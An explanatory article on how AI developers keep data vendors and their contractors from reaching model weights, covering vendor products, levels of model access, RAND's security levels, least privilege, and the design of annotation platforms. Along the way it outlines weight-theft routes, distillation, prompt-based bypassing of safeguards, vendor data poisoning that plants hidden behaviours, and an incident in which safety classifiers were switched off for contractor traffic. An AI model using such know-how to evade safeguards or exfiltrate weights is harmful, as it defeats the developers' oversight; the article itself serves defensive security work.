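# How AI developers keep data vendors away from model weights

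## What are data vendors, and what are model weights?

Companies that develop large AI models buy much of their training data from other companies. A data vendor is an outside firm that supplies training examples, ratings of model answers, test tasks, or the people who produce them. Most of these people are contractors who work for the vendor, not the AI developer. Some never use a model, while others spend their shifts talking to an unreleased one.

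Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Developers therefore try to arrange vendor work so that vendors can supply data without getting a copy of the weights. Whether this works depends on fairly mundane details, such as which systems a contractor's computer can connect to and which passwords give access to them.

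### Weights, checkpoints and inference

A language model is a long, fixed series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. It takes in text as numbers and produces a score for every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Engineers call the layout of these operations the architecture. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model multiplies by and the offsets it adds. RAND, an American research organisation, uses "weights" in this broad sense in its 2024 report on protecting them from theft, which is a standard reference.

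Training sets the values of the weights, which start as random numbers. The software runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its scores with the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages make similar small changes, but towards answers that people prefer or that pass a test. Most vendor work is used in these later stages.

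The training software periodically saves all the weights to disk, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint from late in training is a working model, perhaps nearly as good as the one the developer releases, so an "unreleased model" is usually a checkpoint.

Inference means running the weights on new input, which doesn't change them. When a person chats with a model, the developer's servers run inference and send back text, so the weights don't need to leave those servers.

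The size of a weight file in bytes is the number of weights times the bits each one takes up, divided by eight. The largest model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* of July 2026, and most are stored in a 4-bit format. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual files total 1,453.8 gibibytes, or about 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a page where outsiders offer a converted version. The difference is presumably due to weights that Moonshot keeps at higher precision. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is an 865-gigabyte download, as Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4*.

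The leading American developers do not publish such figures for their best models. In 2024, RAND assumed that model weights took up terabytes and expected them to grow, so "a terabyte or more" is a reasonable working figure. The file can be smaller, because rounding the numbers more coarsely shrinks it, though this reduces the model's quality somewhat. The converted Kimi K3 is about 60% of the original's size.

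A thousand-word answer takes up roughly six kilobytes, so Kimi K3's weights take up as much space as about 260 million such answers.

### What the vendors sell

The simplest product that data vendors sell is the written example. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a 2026 feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a contractor under the pseudonym Katya through two jobs at Mercor, a San Francisco vendor. On the first job, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, the ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and the project stopped after two days. Nobody told Katya whose model the work was for, and managers spoke only of "the client".

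Those lists of criteria, or scoring guides, have become a product in themselves. A model can learn programming by trial and error with little human help because software can check whether a program runs, but no such check exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. Developers therefore pay lawyers, doctors, bankers and others to list in detail what good work requires, and a second model can then grade attempts against the list.

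Ratings are an older kind of data. A contractor usually sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Katya's second job was a variant of this. She rated existing conversations between a chatbot and its users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

Vendors also supply people for adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Kim's *Mercor*, an investor's analysis from February 2026, lists red-teaming among the tasks for which developers need domain experts.

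The newest product is the training environment, software that simulates a workplace where a model practises a task and gets an automatic score. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers about the trade. The vendor might build a copy of a spreadsheet program or a holiday-rental website, and often ships it as a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. The vendor also supplies tasks, each made up of an instruction and a grader. For example, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a given city on given dates, and the grader checks the answer. The developer has its model make many attempts, then uses the scores to adjust the model's weights.

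Most of the interviewees' figures were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A simple website replica costs around $20,000, and one person estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack costs about $300,000. Many contracts are worth six or seven figures a quarter.

The interviews suggest that environment companies often do not know what happens to their product after delivery, so at least some vendors cannot see the training process they supply. When asked whether customers used the environments for trial-and-error training or to produce example solutions for models to imitate, one founder said the question was "pretty hard to answer".

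Mercor is the most visible of the firms. It began in 2023 as a recruitment platform, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), an article about a data breach that Mercor had just confirmed. In November 2026 the company raised money at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive said its network had more than five million experts in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

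That figure includes many people who are not working on a given day. Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a day, more than $4 million in all, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times piece. That is around $130 each, and those contractors make up well under 1% of the network.

The available numbers for Surge AI, a lower-profile rival, are investors' estimates. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* gives about 50,000 contractors, about a dozen leading AI developers as customers, and $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024. Scale AI was once among the largest vendors, with more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024 from work for every major developer. Meta, which competes with Scale's other customers, has since absorbed most of the company, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Handshake and Turing are other established vendors,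 and many small start-ups build only environments.

Vendors commonly serve several rival developers at once. Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also wants Chinese developers as clients. Vendors sell environments with or without exclusivity, and two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. Some developers have moved work in-house, partly to save the vendor's margin and partly to keep their training priorities confidential. OpenAI has built its own platform for human data, Feather, according to Careerflow's *Who Leads the Human Data Market?*, which is a vendor's blog post and not a strong source.

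### Why some of the work needs a live model

A lawyer can write an ideal answer to a legal question without using a model. Writing a scoring guide doesn't require one either, nor does most of the work of building an environment. Ratings are different because of how developers use them.

In the classic procedure, the model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a person picks the best. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model's weights so that its answers score higher with the reward model. But the adjusted model writes differently and makes new mistakes, and the reward model's training data had no human judgements of anything like them. The old ratings compare answers that the current model would no longer give, so the developer collects ratings of the model's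 new output and repeats the process.

OpenAI described this loop in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked several answers to each prompt, and the paper described repeating the cycle with new comparisons from the best model so far. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators wrote prompts and chose between answers from two variants of the model, in weekly batches. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 was more explicit about why they needed to judge answers from the latest version: the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly once the main model's style of answer changed.

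Those papers are old for this field, but there is recent evidence that the newer trade in environments also depends on the current model. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because the training method works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the rate reaches about 70%, the developer may replace the task with a harder one. A task's difficulty therefore depends on the checkpoint, and somebody has to run that checkpoint to measure it. The vendor doesn't have to do this, because the developer can run the attempts and send back a pass rate, or the vendor can calibrate against a model already on sale to the public and accept some error.

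Developers have a similar choice for ratings. They can generate pairs of answers in advance and send them out as plain text, so contractors judge the current model's output without querying the model. This works for single questions. It works badly for long conversations, where each message depends on the previous reply, and hardly at all for red-teaming, where testers choose each probe based on how the model responded to the last one. Contractors need live access to a model for these tasks, and if the aim is to improve or test a model before release, that model has to be an unreleased checkpoint.

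Developers publish little about how much of their contract work takes this form today, but it is fairly safe to infer from how the training works that contractors at most large developers regularly query unreleased checkpoints.

### Six levels of access

"Access to the model" can mean anything from reading a few of its answers to copying the model itself. The following order runs from the least access to the most, and is a working convention, not an industry standard.

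1. No access. The vendor delivers examples, scoring guides or environments and sees nothing of the model.
2. Fixed outputs. The developer generates answers beforehand, and contractors read and rate them. Katya's second job, with its finished conversations, was of this type.
3. Open conversation through a platform. The contractor types anything and reads the reply in a web page that the developer or the vendor runs. The platform decides which model answers and can record every exchange.
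4. An API key, a secret string that lets a program query the model. A script can now send thousands of prompts with nobody at the keyboard, and anyone who copies the string can do the same until the developer cancels it.
5. Logits or fine-tuning. Logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next token, before the software picks one. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the customer's choosing; where a developer sells it as a service, the training happens on the developer's machines and the customer queries the result. The weights stay put in both cases, but the customer learns more about them, or has more influence over them, than ordinary text allows.
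6. Reading the weights. A person or program that can open the files can, unless something else prevents it, copy them.

Query access covers open conversation, API keys and most of what falls under logits and fine-tuning.

Most of the work vendors sell fits within the first three levels. Vendors can write examples and scoring guides without any access to the model. Rating requires fixed outputs or a conversation with the model, and red-teaming by hand requires a conversation. An API key is useful for testing hundreds of tasks automatically or running scripted attacks, though a key to a publicly sold model is often enough. Researchers use logits and fine-tuning, but vendors' ordinary products don't require either. These requirements follow from the tasks themselves, and no developer has published them as rules.

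None of the data work described here requires reading the weights. RAND says that although a developer's own staff and systems use the weights constantly, most of those uses do not need flexible read access to the full set and can go through an interface that resists copying. If that is true of the developer's engineers, it is even more true of a contractor who judges which of two answers is better.

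## Why should a data vendor have no access to the weights?

The case for denying data vendors access to the weights has three premises. A developer can't take back stolen weights, and whoever has them can run the model without monitoring or limits. Every extra person or company with access gives attackers another way in. Vendors don't need to read the weights to do data work. If all three premises hold, giving a vendor access adds risk without benefiting the developer.

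The most important premise is that vendors don't need the weights to do their work. If they did, the developer would have to compare the risk of giving them access with the value of the work, and might accept some risk, as it does with its own engineers. Since the developer gains nothing by giving vendors access, even a small risk is reason enough to refuse, and the developer doesn't have to estimate that risk precisely.

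### What a thief gets

Training a model costs far more than running it. In 2024 RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. Newer models have overtaken both, but someone who steals a model's weights still avoids paying for the training, data collection and research. The thief would need computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

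The developer also loses control over how the model is used. It can monitor queries to its own servers and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's machines. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much either. Further training can remove the refusals, as Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Contractors often work with unreleased checkpoints, which may not have had all their safety training yet.

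Losing the weights is also permanent. A developer can change a leaked password, but it can't change the weights in a thief's copy. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and by early March the full weights were circulating on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protections. The recipients weren't data vendors, but the case shows that weights can leak when outsiders hold legitimate copies.

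The premise has limits. A model with a terabyte or more of weights needs a rack of specialised processors to run at a useful speed, so a lone contractor probably couldn't use it at home, though they could sell or publish the weights. Stolen weights also lose commercial value as better models appear. Nevo accepted this for economic competition between countries, but noted that a thief might still gain years. This loss of value is less reassuring about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. For companies that publish their weights, such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, the premise applies only in the months before release.

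### Could a vendor ever need them?

Ordinary vendor products don't require reading the weights, so any exceptions probably lie outside data work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives its users full access to the weights. A vendor hired for such research might need that access, in which case the second premise would be false for that contract.

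A developer might also be tempted to put a copy of the model on a vendor's servers, perhaps because the vendor already runs the rating platform there. This would only be a convenience, since contractors would see the same text wherever the model ran.

For its third security level, RAND recommends that no third-party service have access to the weights. RAND is an outside body and calls its lists a guide for security teams, not a standard. Developers probably apply this rule to data vendors, given what they stand to lose, but this is an inference.

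### Suppliers as a way in

The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from other industries. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insiders, meaning people who misuse legitimate access or whose access an attacker takes over. From these interviews and the published record it compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights or get closer to them, in nine categories:

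- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around the security system, for instance through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, including model extraction and distillation
- reaching supposedly closed data or networks
- physical entry
- attacks through the supply chain
- recruiting, bribing or coercing people

RAND included an attack vector if it found a real case of its use. It made exceptions when most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack was likely, or when several said a vector had been used in cases that remain secret. The vast majority of the vectors have been used in real attacks, though usually against targets other than AI companies.

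RAND lists "vendors with access to information" as a supply-chain attack vector. If a supplier can reach a company's sensitive data or systems, an attacker can go through the supplier, even when the supplier's own network is completely separate. RAND's example is the US Office of Personnel Management. A hacking group based in China broke in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions of SF-86 records, the detailed personal histories people submit for security clearances. Because the credential was valid, a system that checked only credentials would have let the attackers in.

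The retailer Target had a similar breach. Attackers broke into the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning, then used that company's access to Target's network to reach customer data that the company had no use for. The breach exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

The suppliers RAND has in mind are mostly technology firms, such as the code-hosting site GitHub or consultants who configure servers, and many of them can't do their job without access to something sensitive. A developer has to vet a server consultant and accept the remaining risk, but a data vendor doesn't need the weights, so the developer can leave it without any route to them.

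### Fifty people and fifty thousand

The risk of a compromise grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.01% chance per year (a made-up figure for illustration) of turning malicious or losing their account to an attacker, and that these events are independent. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of people, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

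This gives about 0.5% for 50 people, 95% for Mercor's 30,000 contractors a day, and about 99% for 50,000 people, which is roughly the estimated number for Surge AI.

For small groups, the chance of a leak depends heavily on the risk assumed for each person. Nevo did a similar calculation for 50 employees, each of whom the chief executive trusts at 98%, and got almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. For large groups, the chance remains substantial even when the individual risk is very low. If each person's risk is 0.001%, a tenth of the rate assumed here, the chance of a leak among 50,000 people is still about 39%.

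One objection is that the risks aren't independent. Contractors at one vendor share a login system and may all install the same infected program, so compromises tend to come in clusters. If the risk to each account stays the same, clustering makes a year without any compromise more likely, but it also means more accounts are compromised in a bad year. In the extreme case, where all 50,000 accounts are compromised together or not at all, the yearly chance of any compromise is 0.01%, the same as for a single account.

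But the figure for individuals leaves out the risk from the vendor's central systems. If there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker gets into those systems, and through them into every account, then a vendor with only 50 people has a total yearly risk of about 2.5%. Most of that risk comes from the central systems rather than the staff, so choosing a small vendor wouldn't help much.

One compromised account may yield very little, since a contractor's login might open only a page for rating answers. With 50,000 contractors, a developer should expect about five compromised accounts a year at the assumed rate, whether those accounts can query the model or read its weights. Vetting is unlikely to bring that number to zero, but the developer has more control over what each account can reach. Closing a compromised query account stops the attacker from getting more answers, but an attacker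 who can read the weights may need the account only once to copy them.

So the arithmetic supports the conclusion. It gives developers reason to assume that unauthorized people will get into some contractors' accounts, though not to avoid using many contractors.

### RAND's security levels

RAND has five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5. It defines each level by the kind of attacker a system at that level should stop, and each level includes the measures from those below it.

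| Level | What the system can stop | Examples of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who try every target at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups that spend only moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
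| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that someone could "plausibly" claim stops these attacks. In 2024, RAND thought no one could reach that level yet. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, differed on details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

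For vendors, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most because SL3 covers insider threats and SL2 does not. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A contractor with legitimate access to part of a system is an insider for that part, and so, in effect, is an attacker who has taken over the contractor's account. If a developer at SL2 let vendor staff read the weights, its defences would not be designed to stop them from stealing the weights.

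Moving to SL3 wouldn't make such access practical either. At that level, RAND wants any supplier that can reach sensitive material to have security as strong as the developer's own, and employees with access to the weights to undergo extensive screening every six months. A developer might manage that screening for a few dozen engineers, but it's hard to imagine doing it for a vendor's workforce that changes from one project to the next.

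### Least privilege

The general rule behind all this is least privilege, one of the design principles for secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under it, every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

The main reason to give users and programs only the access they need, according to a passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unwanted effects less likely. If someone does misuse a privilege, there are fewer places to look for the cause.

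RAND lists least privilege at SL1, its lowest security level, so it counts as a basic precaution. For vendors, the principle requires more than a ban on reading weights. Each contractor should get only the access the task requires, and only until the task ends. If a project stops after two days, the contractor's account should not still work on the third.

The rule covers programs as well as people, which matters for training environments. A vendor that ships an environment as a container may have no accounts at the developer, but its software runs on the developer's machines, perhaps close to the model. Saltzer and Schroeder called the safeguard needed here "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure it can't release them. Securing an environment is easier than that, because the container can receive the model's actions and return results without being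 able to open the weight files.

However, least privilege doesn't determine what a job requires, so the argument also relies on the second premise, that a data vendor can do its work without the weights. Outside interpretability researchers might need the weights for their work, in which case least privilege would permit them some access.

### Two directions of flow

Least privilege limits each user's access. Two classic models from the 1970s restrict where information may go, and together they show what a ban on reading the weights does not prevent.

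The first is Bell–LaPadula, which protects secrets. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed it at MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that does research for the government. Every person and every file has a level, such as "secret" or "unclassified". People may not read files above their own level or write to files below it. The second rule stops someone cleared for secrets from copying them into an unclassified file, by mistake or on purpose. Together, the rules let secrets move up to more trusted people but never down to less trusted ones.

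The second model, Biba, protects the integrity of data, meaning its correctness. Ken Biba published it in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He proposed three policies, but only one, strict integrity, had much lasting influence, according to Young's lecture *Modeling Integrity*. Strict integrity reverses the Bell–LaPadula rules, and its levels stand for trustworthiness. A trusted process may not read less trustworthy data, and an untrusted person may not write to more trustworthy files. These rules keep bad input from corrupting data that others rely on.

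Now put the weights and the training process at the high level of both models, and the vendor's contractors at the low one.

| What happens | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor reads the weights | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A contractor's ratings or examples go into training | Allowed | Not allowed |
| The model's answers go to a contractor | Allowed only as an exception | Allowed |

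If the vendor only delivers data and sees nothing of the model, the arrangement fully satisfies Bell–LaPadula's confidentiality rules. But it breaks Biba's integrity rules from the first delivery, because training on the vendor's data gives the vendor a small influence over the weights.

*Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on Biba, explains why leaks and bad data need different defences. A person can't leak a secret without first reading it, so blocking the reading is enough to stop the leak. But a person can put bad information into a system without reading anything there, so the system has to place some trust in whoever supplies its data. Without ever having seen the model, someone at a data vendor could plant examples that give it a hidden behaviour, which is called data poisoning.

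The last row of the table complicates the claim that query access keeps the weights secret. The AI model's answers depend on its weights, so each answer passes a little information about them to the contractor. A strict reading of Bell–LaPadula would forbid this, but the framework lets a system's designers exempt certain trusted programs from its rule against writing information to a lower security level, and the inference software would be one of these. How much the contractor can learn about the weights through this exemption depends on how many answers it can collect and how detailed they are.

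A developer that buys data cannot strictly follow both the Bell–LaPadula and Biba security models. Bell–LaPadula stops information from flowing from the developer to the vendor, and Biba stops it from flowing the other way, so the vendor could not deliver any data. The usual solution is to check incoming data and treat them as more trustworthy once they pass. Integrity then depends on how good the checks are, whereas the ban on reading weights is a yes-or-no rule that a developer can enforce with file permissions.

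### How risk grows with access

Hurel and colleagues have mapped these risks in more detail, though for independent evaluators rather than data vendors. These evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts and three workshops in late 2025.

The paper uses three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and sees the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as logits, or the ability to fine-tune. White-box access opens everything, including the weights. The paper also includes a matrix that rates the risks of eight kinds of access. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them.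 Some of the ratings follow, with a dash where the matrix gives none.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

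Risk grows with access overall, but not in every column. Bypassing safeguards is already a high risk with queries alone, because a clever prompt can be enough. Theft through queries is rated medium because of distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the answers of the first. Theft and accidental exposure rise most clearly when a vendor can read the weights as well as query the model. Accidental exposure can happen, for instance, when someone leaves a weight file in badly configured cloud storage. Limiting the vendor to queries avoids both increases, and by the second premise the developer loses nothing by doing so.

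Evaluators are an imperfect comparison for data vendors. Some evaluators have good reasons to look inside a model, and the paper is meant to make more such access possible. There are also far fewer evaluators. The matrix rates stolen credentials as a medium risk for query access but doesn't account for headcount, and a vendor may have tens of thousands of accounts whose credentials could be stolen. Hurel and colleagues also list competitors among the main threats for model theft, and many vendors serve a developer's competitors.

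The biggest difference is in how the matrix treats training data. Its row for training data covers an evaluator who sees the data and could learn from it how to build a similar model, but no row covers someone who supplies the data. The matrix also has no rating for model manipulation through queries, because an evaluator who only asks questions can't change the model. A contractor who also rates the answers can change it, at least slightly.

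## How is annotation work kept apart from training?

A vendor's work can reach an AI developer in three ways. With file delivery, the vendor sends finished files, and its contractors don't interact with any model. With a vendor-run platform, contractors work on the vendor's website, which queries the developer's model using an API key. With a developer-run platform, contractors log in to a website that the developer operates.

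None of these arrangements requires giving contractors an account on the machines that train the model. They differ in who holds the credentials and how much of the contractors' activity the developer can see.

| | File delivery | Vendor-run platform | Developer-run platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer sends | Instructions, sometimes finished model answers | Instructions and live model answers | Instructions and live model answers, shown on its own web page |
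| What the vendor's side sends | Examples, scoring guides, ratings, environments | Prompts and ratings | Prompts and ratings, typed straight into the developer's system |
| Who holds the credentials | The vendor has an upload credential | The vendor's server has the API key; contractors have vendor logins | The developer's server has the key; contractors have logins for the platform |
| Who vets the people | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, unless the developer adds its own checks |

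Developers publish little about how they keep annotation work apart from training. Job postings, press reports and accounts of an Anthropic risk report describe parts of their systems. This section fills the gaps with general practice for web services and data pipelines, which a particular developer may not follow.

### File delivery

OpenAI has asked contractors to turn long or complex work from their full-time jobs into tasks for measuring AI models. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which quotes an internal document seen by Wired, contractors had to remove or anonymise personal and confidential information before uploading anything. OpenAI pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool for this. No weights leave OpenAI through these uploads, but the uploads can contain other companies' secrets, which each contractor is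 largely responsible for recognising.

A project for OpenAI at the vendor Handshake AI could also keep annotation apart from training, because its freelancers don't need a model to do their work. They develop a persona and write tasks that reflect real work in their occupation. The project has employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at $50 an hour or more, according to a Business Insider report excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*.

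The vendor needs only a credential for uploading. A careful developer sets it up so that the vendor can add files to one folder but can't list or open what is already there. Someone who steals the credential can upload junk but can't read earlier deliveries from this vendor or its rivals.

Training environments are harder to handle because the developer has to run them. Some aren't containers. Barber and Denain mention a lighter format used on a public hub, and point out that most maths problems need no environment. When a delivery includes software, the developer can run it in a sandbox, a closed-off space from which a program can't reach other files or networks. According to its job posting *Software Engineer, RL Data*, Anthropic has engineers who harden its sandboxes. The stated reason is reliability over millions of attempts, so protection against a malicious vendor may be only a side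 benefit.

File delivery keeps the weights safest, but it is a slow way to collect ratings, which go out of date as the model changes.

### Vendor-run platforms

On a vendor-run platform, the vendor's server adds the API key to each query. The key should never reach a contractor's browser, because users can inspect anything a web page loads. Contractors log in with vendor accounts, so the developer may see only one customer sending many prompts.

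Misuse is hard to trace when a vendor's workers all query the model through one shared key. If one contractor among thousands starts collecting answers in bulk, the developer may not be able to separate that person's queries from everyone else's, and cancelling the key stops the whole project. The vendor can attach a worker number to each query, but then the developer has to trust the vendor's numbering. Using a separate key for each project at least limits the disruption.

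More than 900,000 freelancers do tasks for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google on Outlier, a platform run by the vendor Scale AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. It isn't public whether Outlier queries those clients' unreleased models. A 2025 Anthropic job posting for its human feedback system included designing integrations with third-party services for data collection.

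### Developer-run platforms

The evidence for developer-run platforms is better. Anthropic has advertised for engineers to build "novel interfaces for data vendors". Another Anthropic posting, *Staff+ Software Engineer, RL Data Platform*, describes systems that run continuously against live models, sending model samples to people and returning their feedback for training.

OpenAI also builds its own tools. *Software Engineer, Research*, a job posting for its human data team, covers systems for collecting feedback and labelling data "while maintaining high levels of security", but doesn't describe the security. There is less evidence about its Feather platform. Tom's Guide's *What is OpenAI Feather* (2024) found a login page and a trademark application for a data labelling service, which is consistent with guesses on social media that contractors use it.

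On a platform like this, the developer can see each contractor's activity and close one account without stopping the project, but vendors may still choose the contractors. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Anthropic concluded that someone seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

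A developer that runs its own annotation platform also lets tens of thousands of outsiders onto one of its websites. A flaw in that site could give an attacker a foothold much closer to the model than a flaw in a vendor's site, which might expose the vendor's key. Running the platform is therefore safer only if the developer keeps it on a separate network from training, with a single restricted connection to the inference servers.

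### From login to answer

In this example, a contractor is about to compare two answers from an unreleased checkpoint on a platform run by the developer. The steps are general practice except where a company is named.

The contractor first logs in. With single sign-on, one central service checks the contractor's identity and gives access to every tool the project uses, so the developer can end all of that access by closing one account when the contractor leaves. Multifactor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough. A hardware security key is stronger than a code because it won't work on a fake login page at the wrong web address.

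The only contractor login that OpenAI shows publicly is simpler. It is for a community forum for expert trainers, who need an invitation and approval to join and then log in through a link that OpenAI emails them. Anyone who controls a member's email account can therefore get in. OpenAI may well have stricter logins for its rating tools.

The developer can also restrict which computers a login works on. It might require a managed laptop, whose software and settings an administrator controls, to reduce the risk of malware. Or it might give contractors a remote desktop, a computer in a data centre whose screen they view over the internet. A remote desktop can block contractors from copying and pasting to their own machines, but it can't stop them from photographing the screen.

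Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed whether it requires either of these for feedback work. Anthropic lists hardware keys and device authorisation among the controls protecting its weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. These controls presumably apply to staff. Extending them to vendors would be expensive. Laptops for 50,000 people would cost $50 million, assuming $1,000 each.

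After a contractor logs in, the platform assigns a task. It should offer only tasks from the contractor's own project, so that one account doesn't give access to every project, and it should choose them at random. If contractors could pick their own tasks, a group of friends could agree to rate the same items the same way.

When a contractor types a prompt, the platform's server attaches the account and project numbers. If the browser supplied them, a contractor could edit them and pose as someone else.

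The prompt then goes to a gateway, a program that controls which queries reach the model. It checks that the key is valid and hasn't expired, that it covers this project and this model, and that the account is within its daily limit. Expiry makes an old leaked key useless. Restricting a key to one model stops a thief from using it on others, as some contractors did with an Anthropic key in 2026.

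Anthropic's figures can help in setting a daily limit. Its 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges in eleven months, or roughly eight per person per day. Many probably worked only for short spells, so they must have produced well above that average on busy days. A limit of a few hundred a day would probably still rarely get in the way of honest work, and it would stop a script from sending thousands.

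The gateway forwards the prompt to the inference server, which has the weights in memory. That server should accept queries from the gateway but reject logins and file requests from the rating platform. An attacker who takes over the platform can then query the model but not open its files.

The gateway returns only the text of the answer. It withholds the logits, which contractors don't need for rating and which would make model extraction easier.

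The platform logs the prompt, the answers and the account, so the developer can investigate misuse later. This log shouldn't depend on other safety features, as a mistake at Anthropic showed. The company has classifiers, programs meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported that for eleven months, a flag intended only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught for all traffic through the human feedback platforms.

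Anthropic still had the conversations, so it used a model to check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

One wrong setting affected all the vendors at once, which is a drawback of running everything centrally. Separate vendor-run platforms might not all have failed together, but Anthropic would have needed each vendor's logs to find out what had happened.

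### From rating to new checkpoint

When a contractor chooses between two answers, the platform stores the choice with the prompt, both answers, the account number, the time and a label for the checkpoint. If the contractor later turns out to have been guessing, the developer can find and remove all of that person's ratings. Contractors should have permission to add ratings but not to change other people's.

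The safest way to move ratings off the platform is for a program on the training side to fetch them, because the platform then needs no credentials for the training side's storage. If the platform sent the files itself, an attacker who took over the platform would also get those credentials. An attacker can still corrupt ratings before the program fetches them, which is one reason for the checks that follow.

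Common checks on annotators' work include having several people rate the same pair of answers, mixing in questions with known answers, and looking for people who work implausibly fast. DigitalToday reports that Handshake reviews contractors' work on its OpenAI project twice, once with an industry expert, and that OpenAI does a third review. One founder told Barber and Denain that when a model fails every attempt at a task in a training environment, a second person may solve it without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible.

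Some contractors lost their places on ChatGPT projects for secretly using AI, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The project rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. The ban is presumably meant mainly to protect quality, since a chatbot's rating isn't human feedback. But it also helps with confidentiality, because pasting an unreleased model's answer into Grammarly or a detector sends it to another company.

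These checks are mostly designed to catch careless or dishonest work, and someone who plants harmful data on purpose may pass them.

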